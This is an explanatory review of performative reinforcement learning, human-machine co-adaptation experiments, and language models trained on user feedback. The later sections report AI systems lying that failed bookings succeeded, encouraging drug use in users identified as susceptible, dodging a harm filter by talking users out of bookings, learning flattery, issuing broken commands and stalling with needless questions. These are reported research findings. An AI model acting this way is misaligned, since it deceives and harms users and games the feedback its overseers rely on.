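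If the machine chooses almost at random, leaning slightly left in half of the rounds and slightly right in the rest, it succeeds about a quarter of the time. Changing its choice at only one step would not raise its average success rate, because each side is safe in half of the rounds and the choice at the other step is still almost random. But going left at both steps would have succeeded in half of those rounds. Mandal calls such a mixture locally stable but not globally stable. In this example, every possible mixture has a success rate at least one sixteenth below what some single policy would have achieved in the same rounds.

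Local stability is always attainable. A simple learning rule reaches it by gradually raising the probability of actions that lead to more reward, making larger changes in states the machine visits more often. The guarantee for global stability requires the transition probabilities to stay close to a fixed reference, and it leaves a gap of up to γε/(1 − γ)³, where ε is the largest departure from the reference. With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, the gap can be as large as 9, while the most any policy can earn is 10.

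### Searching for the optimal policy

All these methods aim at stability, which in the example of tips and offers means giving up the tips. Chen and Huang (2025), in *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning*, aim at the optimal policy instead. Like iterative feedback tuning in control engineering, their algorithm measures how real results change with the policy:

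1. Choose a random direction *u* in which to change the current policy π slightly.
2. Deploy π + δ*u* and π − δ*u*, where δ is a small number, and measure the value of each in the environment it produces.
3. Repeat this for many directions and combine the differences into an estimate of the slope.
4. In each state, find the action with the steepest upward slope, and move the policy a small way towards choosing it, while keeping a minimum probability for every action.

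The algorithm does not require information about why the value changed. *Trust-Region Optimization for Performative Prediction without Response Modeling* (2026) applies a similar approach to predictors. It proves convergence to points where the real loss has zero slope, which may not be where the loss is lowest.

Chen and Huang prove a stronger result under three assumptions. Rewards and transition probabilities must have limited sensitivity to the policy and respond smoothly to it, and every state must receive at least a share *D* of the visits under any policy. The objective also includes an entropy bonus with weight λ. If λ is large enough compared with the environment's response to the policy, every point where the combined objective has zero slope is optimal for that objective.

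If the transition probabilities are fixed and the rewards respond linearly, their condition becomes

λ ≥ 4εᵣ√*A*/(*D*³(1 − γ)),

where *A* is the number of actions and εᵣ now measures sensitivity to the policy itself. With 10 states, *D* can be at most 0.1. For two actions, a sensitivity of 0.01 and a discount factor of 0.9, λ must be at least 566. A machine with so large an entropy bonus would choose an action that earns a full point more only about 50.04% of the time. The theorem does lead to the optimal policy, but for an objective in which reward hardly counts.

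The algorithm worked in a simulation where this condition is not met. The environment had five states and four actions, and each action's reward equalled the policy's probability of choosing it. Choosing at random earns 0.25 per step, while always choosing the same action earns 1. Retraining started from the random policy and stayed there, because all four actions looked equally good. The new algorithm found much better policies with an entropy weight of 0.5. The theorem would require a weight of at least 20,000, so its guarantee does not explain this success.

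An ordinary *policy gradient* estimates how the total reward would change if the machine took some actions more often in a fixed environment. In *Performative Policy Gradient*, Basu, Das and colleagues (2025) use a model of the environment's response to add two terms, one for the change in rewards and one for the change in transition probabilities. On a grid where a second agent responds to the first, their method reached a value of about 18 after 1,000 rounds, while a retraining method stayed near 0.

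Basu and colleagues' guarantee is weaker than their paper's claim of convergence to optimal policies suggests. Even in the most favourable case they analyse, the guarantee allows a permanent shortfall of *R*/(1 − γ) when rewards lie between −*R* and *R*, which is half the distance between the worst and best possible policy values. They note that the shortfall disappears if the policy's influence on the environment fades over time.

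### What each method has to observe

The methods disagree about what to do in the example of tips and offers. Suppose ε is 0.2 and the app sends tips 10% of the time. Tips then earn 0.48 and offers earn 0.52. Leaving out any penalty or entropy bonus, the methods estimate the effect of sending more tips as follows:

| Method | What it uses | Estimated slope |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining | Rewards of tips and offers under the current policy | 0.48 − 0.52 = −0.04 |
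| Basu and colleagues | The same rewards and a model of how they respond | −0.04 + 0.16 = 0.12 |
| Chen and Huang | Average reward with 15% tips and with 5% tips | (0.521 − 0.509)/0.1 = 0.12 |

Retraining needs the least information, but it updates the policy in the wrong direction. It also puts the least burden on people, who face one new policy per round, chosen because it looked best on the latest data.

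Measuring the slope directly means trying out policies on people just to measure their effects. In the table, the two trial policies differ by 0.012 in average reward. If each interaction either succeeds or fails, the app needs about 31,000 interactions under each policy before the difference is three times its standard error. Halving the change in policy would halve the difference and quadruple the number of interactions needed.

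The number of trials also grows quickly with the accuracy required. In Chen and Huang's theorem, it is roughly proportional to 1/*e*⁴, where *e* is the permitted error, so halving the error takes about 16 times as many trials. Their simulation, with only five states, evaluated about 800,000 trial policies. A computer calculated each policy's value exactly, but a trial with people would also have to last until they had adjusted to the policy. If that took a week and the trials ran one after another, they would take more than 15,000 years. A company could run trials in parallel on separate groups of users only if the groups did not affect each other in the way that drivers on the same roads do.

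A correct model of how people respond to the policy removes most of this problem. If the app's engineers knew the form of the two reward formulas, they would know that the gap of 0.04 between offers and tips equals 2εθ. They could then work out from a single deployment that ε is 0.2 and that the best share of tips is 25%. But this calculation depends on how people change when the policy changes, which data from one policy cannot confirm. If people tired of tips faster than the formula predicts, the engineers would find out only after deploying the new policy.

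The app's optimal policy earns more because it uses free tips to change how people respond, which sells more offers. From 2023, experiments tested whether a machine could use a policy gradient to steer real people's behaviour.

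## Experiments with people facing machines that adapt, from 2023

Researchers have tested most of the theory of retraining only in simulation, using a formula in place of people. Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden (2023), in *Human adaptation to adaptive machines converges to game-theoretic equilibria*, ran three experiments in which people faced a machine that adapted to them. Each experiment had 20 participants, recruited online, and nobody took part in more than one. The machine used a different learning method in each experiment, and the method largely determined whether the person or the machine did better.

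### A bar on a screen

Participants saw a black bar and moved a mouse or finger sideways to make it as short as possible. Their position, *h*, ran from −1 at the left edge of the window to 1 at the right. The bar's height also depended on a number *m*, which the machine chose and participants could not see. Each party had a cost to minimise:

person's cost = ½*h*² + (7/30)*m*² − (1/3)*hm* + (2/15)*h* − (22/75)*m* + 12/125

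machine's cost = ½*m*² + *h*² − *hm*

The bar showed the square root of the person's cost, which made small differences easier to see. The person's cost is zero at *h* = 0.1 and *m* = 0.7, and the machine's is zero when both numbers are zero. Since neither party controls both numbers, the outcome depends on how each responds to the other. The researchers chose the costs so that three standard solutions from game theory would fall in different places:

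- At the *Nash equilibrium*, both actions are best responses. For a fixed *m*, the person does best at *h* = *m*/3 − 2/15. For a fixed *h*, the machine does best at *m* = *h*. Both conditions hold only at *h* = *m* = −0.2.
- At the *Stackelberg equilibrium* with the person leading, the person anticipates that *m* will equal *h*, so their cost becomes 0.4*h*² − 0.16*h* + 0.096. This is lowest at *h* = 0.2.
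- In a *consistent conjectural variations equilibrium*, each party has a model of how the other's action changes with its own and does the best it can given that model, and both models are correct. In this game, *m* then rises by 1.35 for each unit of *h*, and *h* falls by 0.54 for each unit of *m*.

The costs at these points follow from the two formulas:

| Outcome | *h* | *m* | Person's cost | Machine's cost |
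|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0.144 | 0.020 |
| Stackelberg equilibrium, person leading | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.080 | 0.020 |
| Consistent conjectural variations equilibrium | 0.276 | 0.373 | 0.060 | 0.043 |
| Machine's optimum | 0 | 0 | 0.096 | 0 |

### A faster machine helped the person

In the first experiment, the machine reduced its own cost by gradient descent. Sixty times a second, it moved *m* a fraction α of the way towards *h*. The researchers tried seven values of α, each in two trials of 40 seconds. With α = 0, the machine held *m* at −0.2 throughout, and with α = 1, it copied *h* immediately.

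People settled near the Nash equilibrium when the machine did not adapt and near the Stackelberg equilibrium when it copied them, and the outcome shifted gradually between the two as the machine adapted faster. Someone who nudges the cursor against a slow machine sees only the direct effect on the bar. Against a fast machine, they also see the effect of its response, so they can take the lead without knowing the machine is there. Moving from the Nash to the Stackelberg equilibrium cuts the person's predicted cost by almost half and leaves the machine's the same.

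The two extremes are easy cases, because at both the machine follows a fixed rule and the person only has to find the shortest bar. *Effect of Adaptation Rate and Cost Display in a Human-AI Interaction Game* (Isa, Wu and colleagues, 2024) provides better evidence about the speeds in between. It repeats the experiment with 30 people in each of three versions, in which the person, the machine or both controlled two numbers instead of one. Play again ended near the Nash equilibrium with a slow machine and near the Stackelberg equilibrium with a fast one, and it ended about halfway between them at a medium speed.

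Isa and colleagues then gave another 30 people a grid of shaded dots showing the cost at positions near the cursor. With this extra information, play moved back towards the Nash equilibrium. The costs on the grid were correct only if the machine's action stayed the same, so they were misleading when the machine was fast. In the bar game, someone at the Stackelberg equilibrium has a cost of 0.080, and a grid like this would show a cost of 0.044 at *h* = −0.067. If they moved there, the machine would respond and their cost would rise to 0.108. People who trusted the grid were making the same mistake as a company that retrains on its latest data as if the data were fixed.

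### An alternating scheme with real people

The second experiment put a person inside an alternating scheme. The machine started with the policy *m* = *h* and went through ten rounds, each with two 20-second trials:

1. It played *m* = *Lh* in one trial and *m* = *Lh* + δ in the other, where δ is a constant.
2. It divided the change in the person's median action by the change in its own. The result, *s*, is a human model that consists of a single slope.
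3. It adopted the best response to this model, which for these costs is a new *L* of (1 − 2*s*)/(1 − *s*).

If people always respond optimally to the current policy, the rounds go as follows:

| Round | Machine's policy: change in *m* per unit of *h* | Person's response: change in *h* per unit of *m* | Person's cost | Machine's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −0.20 | 0.080 | 0.020 |
| 2 | 1.17 | −0.35 | 0.071 | 0.031 |
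| 3 | 1.26 | −0.44 | 0.065 | 0.036 |
| Limit | 1.35 | −0.54 | 0.060 | 0.043 |

The person's slope is negative because they move right partly to pull *m* up towards 0.7. If the machine raises *m* itself, they have less reason to move. The machine's cost is lower when *h* is near zero, so raising *m* looks worthwhile and the machine adopts a steeper policy. But a steeper policy gives the person more control over *m*, so they move further right. The machine's cost more than doubles during the scheme, even though in every round its model of the person is correct for the policy it has just used.

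Chasnov and colleagues prove that the limit is a stable fixed point for people who respond optimally. Near it, each round roughly halves the remaining error in *L*.

After ten rounds with real people, both parties' policies had moved significantly from where they started, and neither differed significantly from the predicted limit. For actions, the paper's main text reports no significant shift, but its supplementary tests show that the final actions differed significantly from both the starting equilibrium and the predicted limit, so people had apparently moved only part of the way. The person gained from the shift and the machine lost.

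At this fixed point, both parties' models correctly predict what happens and how the other would react to a small change. The earlier example of the assistant that people come to rely on did not meet the second condition. Even with correct models on both sides, the outcome is inefficient. At *h* = 0.05 and *m* = 0.3, the person's cost would be 0.032 and the machine's 0.033, both lower than at the equilibrium.

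People do not usually reach such an equilibrium by themselves. *Evolutionarily stable conjectures and other regarding preferences in duopoly games* reviews laboratory markets in which two human sellers choose how much to produce. Consistent conjectures predict more output than the Nash equilibrium, but the review reports that output is usually at or below the Nash level. In the bar game, one party was a program that the researchers wrote to carry out the required updates.

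### Steering people to the machine's optimum

The third machine also started with *m* = *h* and had ten rounds of two trials. In each round it played *m* = *Lh* and then a slightly steeper policy, compared its costs in the two trials, and changed *L* in the direction that lowered its cost. This is a policy gradient. Like iterative feedback tuning in control engineering, it requires no model of the other side, and the machine never estimated what people were trying to achieve.

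A person who faces the policy *m* = *Lh* does best at

*h* = (22*L* − 10)/(35*L*² − 50*L* + 75),

which is zero when *L* = 5/11. With that policy, the person's cost is about 0.096 + 0.4*h*². Moving in either direction makes the bar taller, so the person stays at zero, where the machine's cost is also zero. The person is responding optimally to what they see, but the machine has chosen what they see.

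Over the ten rounds, people moved from near the Stackelberg equilibrium to near the machine's optimum. By the end, neither party's actions differed significantly from that optimum, although the policies still did. The lack of a significant difference in actions is only weak evidence that play reached the optimum exactly, because the remaining gap was about 0.7 standard deviations (*P* = 0.06 and 0.07). The paper reports a sample of 20 people, but its test statistics for this experiment fit a sample of ten, and a larger sample might have made the gap significant. Ten rounds may also have been too few, since even with exact measurements and optimal human responses, *L* would still be about 0.47 in the last round, slightly above 5/11.

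The shift itself is much better established. It was large compared with the variation between people, and it recurred when Chasnov and colleagues changed the machine's starting policy, placed its optimum at nine different points, or used non-quadratic cost functions.

The harm to participants was small. Their predicted cost rises from 0.080 to 0.096, which makes the bar about 10% taller, and they would still do better than at the Nash equilibrium. The comparison with the second experiment matters more for the theory. Both machines began with the same policy and had the same number of trials. The one that repeatedly gave its best response to an accurate human model ended with a higher cost, while the one that measured the effect of changing its policy reduced its cost to nearly zero. In the earlier example of tips and offers, retraining gave up the tips for the same reason.

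A machine can use similar trials to benefit the person. Isa, Ratliff and Burden (2025), in *A Learning Algorithm That Attains the Human Optimum*, gave both parties the same cost, ½*h*² + ½*m*², but only the person could see it. Suppose the machine has found that the person prefers *h* = 0, but estimates the best *m* as 0.6 instead of 0. It plays *m* = *h* + 0.6, which lets the person change *m* by moving. The person moves to −0.3, which makes *h* worse but lowers *m* to 0.3. The machine takes 0.3 as its next estimate, and in the following rounds the estimate falls to 0.15, 0.075 and so on.

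This worked with 80 people in the simplest version and with 20 in each of three versions with more dimensions. The machine's estimates approached the person's optimum within ten rounds and closely matched the simulations.

### How far the bar game extends

Chasnov and colleagues collected their data in 2020 and published the study in *Scientific Reports* in 2025. The two follow-up studies show that the findings hold when the game changes, but they are not independent replications because they come from the same group at the University of Washington.

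In all these games, the researchers decided what people should want. This let them calculate the equilibria in advance, but Isa and colleagues call it a key limitation of their own study. Drivers and patients have no bar that displays their cost. A machine can instead estimate the person's cost as it goes along. In *Model predictive game control for personalized and targeted interactive assistance*, a robot did this while helping 20 people with wrist movements, and in a representative case its estimate settled within about 20 seconds. A steady estimate can still be wrong, and it is harder to check when the true cost is unknown.

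Sessions in the 2023 study lasted 10 to 14 minutes, and everyone received $2 regardless of performance. In the second and third experiments, the machine's policy stayed fixed during each trial, and people had 20 seconds to find their best response. Their goal never changed, and the researchers could predict their response from the current policy alone. Theories of performative prediction assume this situation. The results support that assumption for a simple task with quick feedback but provide no evidence about lasting adaptation, such as people losing a skill or coming to depend on a machine.

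People also had no reason to behave strategically across trials. Someone who understood the third machine might have accepted a taller bar for a few trials to mislead it about which policies lowered its cost. Chasnov and colleagues note that reasoning at this level could reduce the machine's advantage, though a machine could then reason a level higher.

### Interfaces that learn a person's muscle signals

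Burden's group has also studied people learning a new skill. *UW research team applies game theory to create a new framework* (Gillam, 2026) describes an experiment that Maneeshika Madduri led with Burden and Amy Orsborn. Participants wore a strip of electrodes on the forearm and tensed their muscles to make a cursor follow a target on a screen. A *decoder*, the program that turns muscle signals into cursor movement, adapted to each person as they learned to use it.

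The researchers modelled this as a game in which the person and the decoder both want accurate tracking but each has a cost of effort. In a simple version, the person produces a muscle signal of *E* for each unit of intended speed, and the decoder multiplies the signal by *D*. Tracking is perfect when *DE* = 1. The person minimises (1 − *DE*)² + 0.04*E*², and the decoder minimises (1 − *DE*)² + λ*D*², where λ is a penalty that the engineer sets. Setting each party's choice to its best response gives these fixed points:

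| Decoder's penalty λ | Person's effort *E* | Decoder's multiplier *D* | Share of intended speed achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.70 | 1.40 | 98% |
| 0.04 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 96% |
| 0.16 | 1.36 | 0.68 | 92% |

The engineer can therefore almost double the person's effort by changing a decoder setting, with only a small loss of accuracy. Burden suggests using this in rehabilitation to bring out muscle activity that is hard to produce on instruction. The forgetting term in the rehabilitation robot had a similar purpose.

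In the real experiment, the decoder's learning rate and penalty affected both performance and users' observed behaviour. Waggoner (2026), in *On the Identifiability of User Adaptation in Co-Adaptive Neural Interfaces*, accepts this but questions whether it shows that the users adapted. The experiment's researchers estimated each person's response rule by fitting a straight line between the cursor task and the muscle signals over periods when the decoder was fixed. Changing the decoder also changes the situations people face, which alone can change the fitted line.

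Suppose someone's muscle signal equals the tracking error up to 1 and then stays at 1, because they can't push any harder. With a good decoder, the errors are 0.5 and 1, the signals are also 0.5 and 1, and the fitted slope is 1. With a poor decoder, the errors are 1 and 2, both signals are 1, and the slope of the best-fitting line through zero is 0.6. The person's response rule is the same in both cases. The slope differs because the two decoders produce different ranges of error, a coverage effect that looks like lasting adaptation.

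Waggoner's formal proof covers the opposite mistake, in which a person's rule changes but the changes cancel out within each period, so the fitted line stays the same. The proof shows that the method can fail, but gives no estimate of how much this affected the actual data. As a remedy, Waggoner suggests adding random changes to the decoder that do not depend on what the person is doing. The second bar experiment similarly added a constant to the machine's policy and measured the response.

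It is also unclear how much a decoder should adapt. Merel, Pianto and colleagues (2015) prove in *Encoder-Decoder Optimization for Brain-Computer Interfaces* that, under their model's assumptions, a decoder and user who adapt together cannot outperform the best fixed decoder with a user who learns it optimally. An engineer who doesn't know the best fixed decoder in advance may still need adaptation to get close to it.

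According to *Neural Plasticity in Sensorimotor Brain–Machine Interfaces*, a review of devices that read brain signals, fully retraining the decoder every day disrupts the user's learning, but with occasional updates users become about as skilled as with a fixed decoder. Models of such systems can also become unstable if the user and the decoder learn at badly matched rates.

### People who know that a recommender is learning

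Users of a music or video site may think about what it will recommend later, whereas users of a neural interface just try to make it work now. Suppose a viewer values a cat video at 1 and expects the next ten videos to be worth 0.5 each if they ignore it. If they believe clicking would fill those ten places with cat videos worth only 0.2 each, clicking is worth 3 in total and ignoring the video is worth 5. The viewer therefore ignores a video they would enjoy, and the site may treat this as a sign that they dislike cats.

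Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, tested whether people behave this way. They built a music player and recruited 750 people, keeping 657 after excluding those with technical faults, failed attention checks or extreme behaviour. Everyone had two five-minute listening sessions and could like, dislike, skip or replay songs. The player chose the songs at random, so any difference between groups had to come from what the researchers told them.

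The researchers told half the participants that they would receive personal recommendations at the end, and the other half that the study was about the tastes of the general population. Before the second session, they also told one group that the algorithm would give more weight to likes and dislikes, and another that it would give more weight to listening time. They told a third group nothing about the algorithm.

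Participants who believed that likes and dislikes mattered most used them 1.9 times as much as those who believed that listening time mattered most. On almost all the measures, people who expected personal recommendations also behaved differently from those who did not.

A simpler possible explanation for the figure of 1.9 is that people took the information as a hint about what the researchers wanted. If they were trying to improve their own recommendations, the information should have had more effect on those who expected recommendations than on those who did not. Cen and colleagues found no significant difference between the two groups in this effect. They argue that such hints cannot be the main cause of their results, and that people who did not expect recommendations may have acted strategically out of habit, which would make the groups look more alike. The effect of expecting recommendations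 is stronger evidence, because that message did not tell people which buttons to use.

These results are a problem for any scheme that fits a model of human behaviour to clicks. If a site switches from counting likes to measuring listening time and its users find out, how they respond may change even though their tastes have not. As with Lucas's firms and the investment tax credit, the change can begin before the site makes any new recommendations.

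In a survey after the experiment, nearly half the participants said they act strategically on real platforms. Some ignore songs they like to avoid hearing too many similar ones, and others browse in private mode or keep separate accounts for different moods.

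## Language models trained on feedback from the users they influence, 2024 to 2026

People who use a chatbot also leave signals that its developer can learn from, such as a thumbs-up on a reply. In this loop the chatbot is the machine policy, because it chooses a reply to every prompt. The human model is usually a *reward model*, a second program trained on human judgements to predict which outputs people will prefer. It is only a partial human model, because it predicts how people will rate a reply but not what they will do with the advice or whether they will want something different next year.

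### Reward models that go stale

In the standard procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), engineers first train a language model to imitate good replies. The model then writes two replies to each of many prompts, and people pick the one they prefer. The engineers fit the reward model to these choices, usually with the formula

chance that people prefer reply A to reply B = 1/(1 + exp(score of B − score of A)).

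A reply that scores one point higher should win 73% of the time, and one that scores two points higher should win 88%. Finally, reinforcement learning adjusts the language model so that its replies score higher.

The reward model has learned only from the original language model's replies. As training changes the replies, the reward model's scores for them keep rising, but people's opinion of them levels off or falls. Engineers call this *overoptimisation*. They usually limit it with a penalty that grows as the language model moves away from the original.

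Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, argue that the standard procedure can miss the best policy even with unlimited judgements and unlimited training, because the best-fitting reward model depends on which policy wrote the replies. Suppose people like five-sentence summaries best, and the original model nearly always writes between one and four sentences. The longer summary then wins almost every comparison. A reward model that can only add or subtract a fixed amount per sentence will learn to add, and the language model will learn to write ten sentences. If the comparisons had been between summaries of eight and nine sentences, the same reward model would have learned to subtract.

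The argument holds only if the reward model is too simple to represent people's judgements exactly, which Ackermann and colleagues consider the normal case. AREA had the same weakness when it had too few features.

Their correction reuses the old judgements but gives more weight to pairs that the current language model would be likely to write:

weight = (current chance of A/original chance of A) × (current chance of B/original chance of B).

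If the current model is three times as likely as the original to write one summary and twice as likely to write the other, the pair counts six times. Ackermann and colleagues prove that, as the data grow, a reward model fitted this way becomes as accurate on the current policy's replies as any model in its family. They add that the whole procedure still may not reach the best policy.

The full formula for the weight also contains the probability that people prefer A to B, in both the numerator and the denominator. These terms cancel only if people would judge the same pair the same way after the policy changes, so the correction handles a coverage effect but not lasting adaptation.

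The experiments used a larger reward model in place of people. The researchers refitted the small reward model at intervals, and each time they reset the penalty to measure distance from the latest policy instead of the original one. With three stages of training, a small model's summaries beat the reference summaries 74% of the time, compared with 63% under the standard method. On chatbot replies, the gain was only about three percentage points.

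It is less clear that the weights caused the improvement. In a comparison with one training run per method, the standard method won 59.6% of the time and the full method 71.7%. Resetting the penalty while keeping the stale reward model raised the win rate to 67.5%, about two thirds of the full method's gain. The researchers also raised the weights to the power of 0.001 to stop a few pairs from dominating. A pair that the current model is a million times as likely to write as before then counts at most 1.4% more.

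### Fresh judgements in every round

The more direct remedy is to alternate between training the model with RLHF and refitting the reward model to people's judgements of the current model's replies. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) tested this with a simulated judge. Overoptimisation shrank from round to round as the reward model matched the judge more closely, but the improvement began to level off after three rounds and the problem never disappeared. Restarting each round from the original language model was most reliable, although it left less room for optimisation.

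Companies can collect fresh judgements cheaply from their own users. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a reward model that predicts how often users will give a chatbot's reply a "Love Reaction". Across ten past updates of the chatbot, the predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.95. But the paper warns that the score mainly captures a positive tone, and recommends using it only with separate checks of helpfulness, accuracy and safety.

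After a failed experiment, the developers of another chatbot decided against training directly on such scores and used them only to help rank candidate replies. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) reports that users seldom gave a thumbs-up to a clarifying question, even when it led to a better answer later, so the reward model came to favour long answers over questions. Users also tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when the chatbot was thanking them or wishing them good night, and the reward model learned to favour flattery. Some kinds of conversation attracted far more positive ratings than others, so the reward model could score well by recognising the kind of conversation rather than the quality of the reply.

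Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, has run a much faster loop. It turns users' interactions with its coding model into rewards and can release a retrained version every five hours. Its engineers prefer real users to simulated ones because a simulation adds errors of its own. According to a summary of Cursor's post on daily.dev, users kept the model's edits 2.28% more often and sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages. But the model also learned to issue broken commands to avoid negative rewards. It learned to put off edits by asking unnecessary questions, whereas a different signal taught a chatbot to ask too few. Frequent retraining keeps a reward model up to date with the current policy, but it does not correct a signal that rewards the wrong thing.

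Cursor's model for suggesting the next edit is a more benign example. Cursor reported that, after training on users' responses, the model made 21% fewer suggestions and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Users therefore accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) and had fewer to reject.

### Training on users who are easy to sway

A language model can also earn better ratings by exploiting weaknesses in the people who rate it. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied this with simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. In each round, a language model with ordinary safety training talked with users played by other language models, which gave a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. Training then made the well-rated replies more likely before the next round.

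In one setting, the user wanted to book a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error that the user could not see. Users tended to give poor ratings when the model admitted the error. Within a few rounds, the model learned to say the booking had succeeded, or to suggest the trip was a bad idea. In another, users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as taking drugs. They rewarded it for agreeing, and it learned to encourage them.

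Not all real users of a therapy chatbot would reward such replies, so the researchers made only some of the simulated users susceptible. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to identify them from their background descriptions and encouraged harmful behaviour only in conversations with them.

A small calculation shows why training favours this. Suppose sound advice gets a thumbs-up from 80% of ordinary users and 20% of susceptible ones, while harmful encouragement gets one from 10% and 90%:

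| Policy | Thumbs-up overall, with 2% of users susceptible |
|---|---|
| Sound advice for everyone | 78.8% |
| Harmful encouragement for everyone | 11.6% |
| Harmful encouragement for susceptible users only | 80.2% |

The targeted policy has the highest rating. A company that looked only at the average would see satisfaction rise by 1.4 points.

Standard benchmarks of flattery and toxic language also failed to detect the problem, since the models trained with 2% susceptible users scored the same as before training. When the researchers mixed ordinary safety examples into the training data, the benchmark scores improved but the harmful replies hardly decreased, even when safety examples made up as much as three quarters of the data. The researchers also had another language model remove harmful conversations before training. In the booking task, this stopped the trained model from lying about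 bookings, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead, which is harder to detect.

Williams and colleagues wrote the instructions for the simulated users, so the results do not show how common such users are. They say that repeated trials on real people would have been costly and might have been unethical, and they argue that their findings matter as long as a small minority of real users would reward harmful replies. The simulated users also did not change from one round to the next, so the model was exploiting flaws in a fixed response rule.

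### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o that the company released to ChatGPT users on April 24 and 25, 2025. The updated model flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone, so the case does not show how much of the problem came from the thumbs data.

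Before the release, OpenAI tested the update on a small share of users, who seemed to like it. Such trials measure ratings, preferences between replies and patterns of use. They were not an independent check, because a model trained partly to get thumbs-up ratings should do well on a test that counts them. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update anyway. The company began withdrawing it on April 28.

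OpenAI said in an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. But long-term satisfaction can also reflect the model's influence. *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* summarises a 2026 study by Cheng and colleagues, in which flattering replies made people less willing to take responsibility and repair conflicts with others. The replies also increased people's trust in the AI, preference for it and dependence on it. If these users stay longer and give higher ratings, measures of long-term satisfaction would rise despite the harm.

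### People who pick up an AI's bias

In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) measured whether an AI trained on people's judgements changes the judgements of others. In their first experiment, 50 people each saw 100 arrays of 12 faces for half a second and said whether the faces were on average more happy or more sad. Exactly half the arrays were more sad, but participants chose "more sad" 53% of the time.

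The researchers then trained a neural network on these answers. It chose "more sad" for 65% of new arrays. To find out why, they trained the network on two artificial sets of answers with the same three-point bias. The network's bias stayed at three points when the answers were otherwise accurate, but it chose "more sad" every time when they were otherwise random.

The second result occurs because, if 53% of the answers are "more sad" and nothing else about them is predictable, "more sad" is the best guess for every array. A model of the humans that estimated this rate at 53% would be correct. The amplification comes from the policy of always giving the more likely answer. A network that chose "more sad" at random 53% of the time would predict answers less accurately but would not amplify the bias.

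A new group of participants first judged arrays on their own, choosing "more sad" 49.9% of the time. They then judged 300 more, and after each answer they saw the network's answer and could change their own. They changed their answer on about a third of the trials where the network's differed from theirs. More importantly, the answers they gave before seeing the network's also shifted, from 51% "more sad" in the first block of trials to 61% in the last.

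In a comparison group, people took the place of the network. After studying the original answers, they chose "more sad" 55% of the time, which was not significantly different from the first group. Participants who saw these answers did not become more biased over time. When the researchers told people that the network's answers came from another person, their bias grew, but less than when they knew the answers came from an AI. Both the network's stronger bias and people's view of AI therefore seem to have contributed.

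The experiment shows that people's response rule can change within a single session. It doesn't show how long the change lasts, because the researchers measured it while the network was still giving answers. The influence can also be helpful, since people who worked with an accurate AI became more accurate.

The researchers did not complete the loop, which would have required training a second network on the influenced participants and showing its answers to more people. Cursor does retrain its model on users the model has affected, but the results above measure how people treated the model's suggestions, not whether the suggestions changed how they program. In research on creative work, several experiments found that AI help can improve each person's work while making different people's work more alike, but Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno report that nobody had studied what happens when that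 work trains the next AI. No published study appears to have repeatedly retrained a model on real users' feedback and measured how the retrained models changed those users.

### Models that learn from different audiences

Feedback can also change a model through a coverage effect, in which the model's behaviour affects who uses it while people's opinions stay the same. *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop in which people choose an AI that suits their politics, the AI learns from its users, and the resulting differences between AIs attract still more one-sided audiences.

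An earlier experiment with 1,884 Americans provides some evidence for the first step. Democrats were more likely to choose Claude and Republicans to choose Grok, even when the researchers paid them for accurate answers.

For the second step, Törnberg and colleagues trained two copies of the same language model on synthetic feedback based on opinion surveys. One copy's audience was 90% Democratic and the other's was 90% Republican. The researchers then asked both copies 160 survey questions that had not appeared in training and on which the parties differ widely. They repeated this five times with each of three models. On average, the copies gave different answers to 12% of the questions for Mistral-7B, 21% for GPT-OSS-20B and 41% for Qwen2.5-1.5B. In every run, the copy with the Democratic audience gave answers that were on average more popular with Democrats.

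The effect partly extended to new topics. When the researchers removed a whole subject, such as economic policy, from the training questions, the Qwen copies still differed on 40% of the questions about it under the original prompt. The effect transferred less strongly and less consistently in the other two models.

The researchers chose a 90/10 split to make any effect easy to detect, so these percentages are not estimates of what happens in the market. The synthetic users were also more uniform than real ones. Each simulated Democrat preferred whichever available answer was most popular among Democrats, even if many real Democrats would have chosen another. Always choosing the most likely answer makes a majority preference look unanimous, as it did with the network that judged faces. Some of the divergence may also be due to chance, because the main experiment included no pairs of copies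 trained on the same audience for comparison.

A smaller test gives some idea of how much is chance. The researchers replaced part of each copy's feedback with feedback from the whole survey population:

| Share of feedback from the whole population | Questions the two copies answered differently |
|---|---|
| 0% | 31.9% |
| 25% | 21.3% |
| 50% | 16.9% |
| 75% | 10.0% |
| 100% | 3.8% |

At 100%, both copies learned from the same population, so the remaining 3.8% is probably mostly chance. The test used a smaller model, and each row comes from a single run.

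The researchers simulated the full loop with 5,000 artificial users and four AI models. A simpler version shows when differences grow. Place two models at equal distances *d* to the left and right of centre, on a scale from −1 to 1, and put half the users at each end. If users choose by the simulation's formula with a sensitivity of 2, which is within the range that Törnberg and colleagues infer from the human experiment, the average user of the right-hand model is at tanh(2*d*). (The function tanh is close to its input for small numbers and never exceeds 1.) After each round, suppose the model moves to a fraction *k* of that position, because the developer also pulls it towards the centre:

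new distance = *k* × tanh(2*d*).

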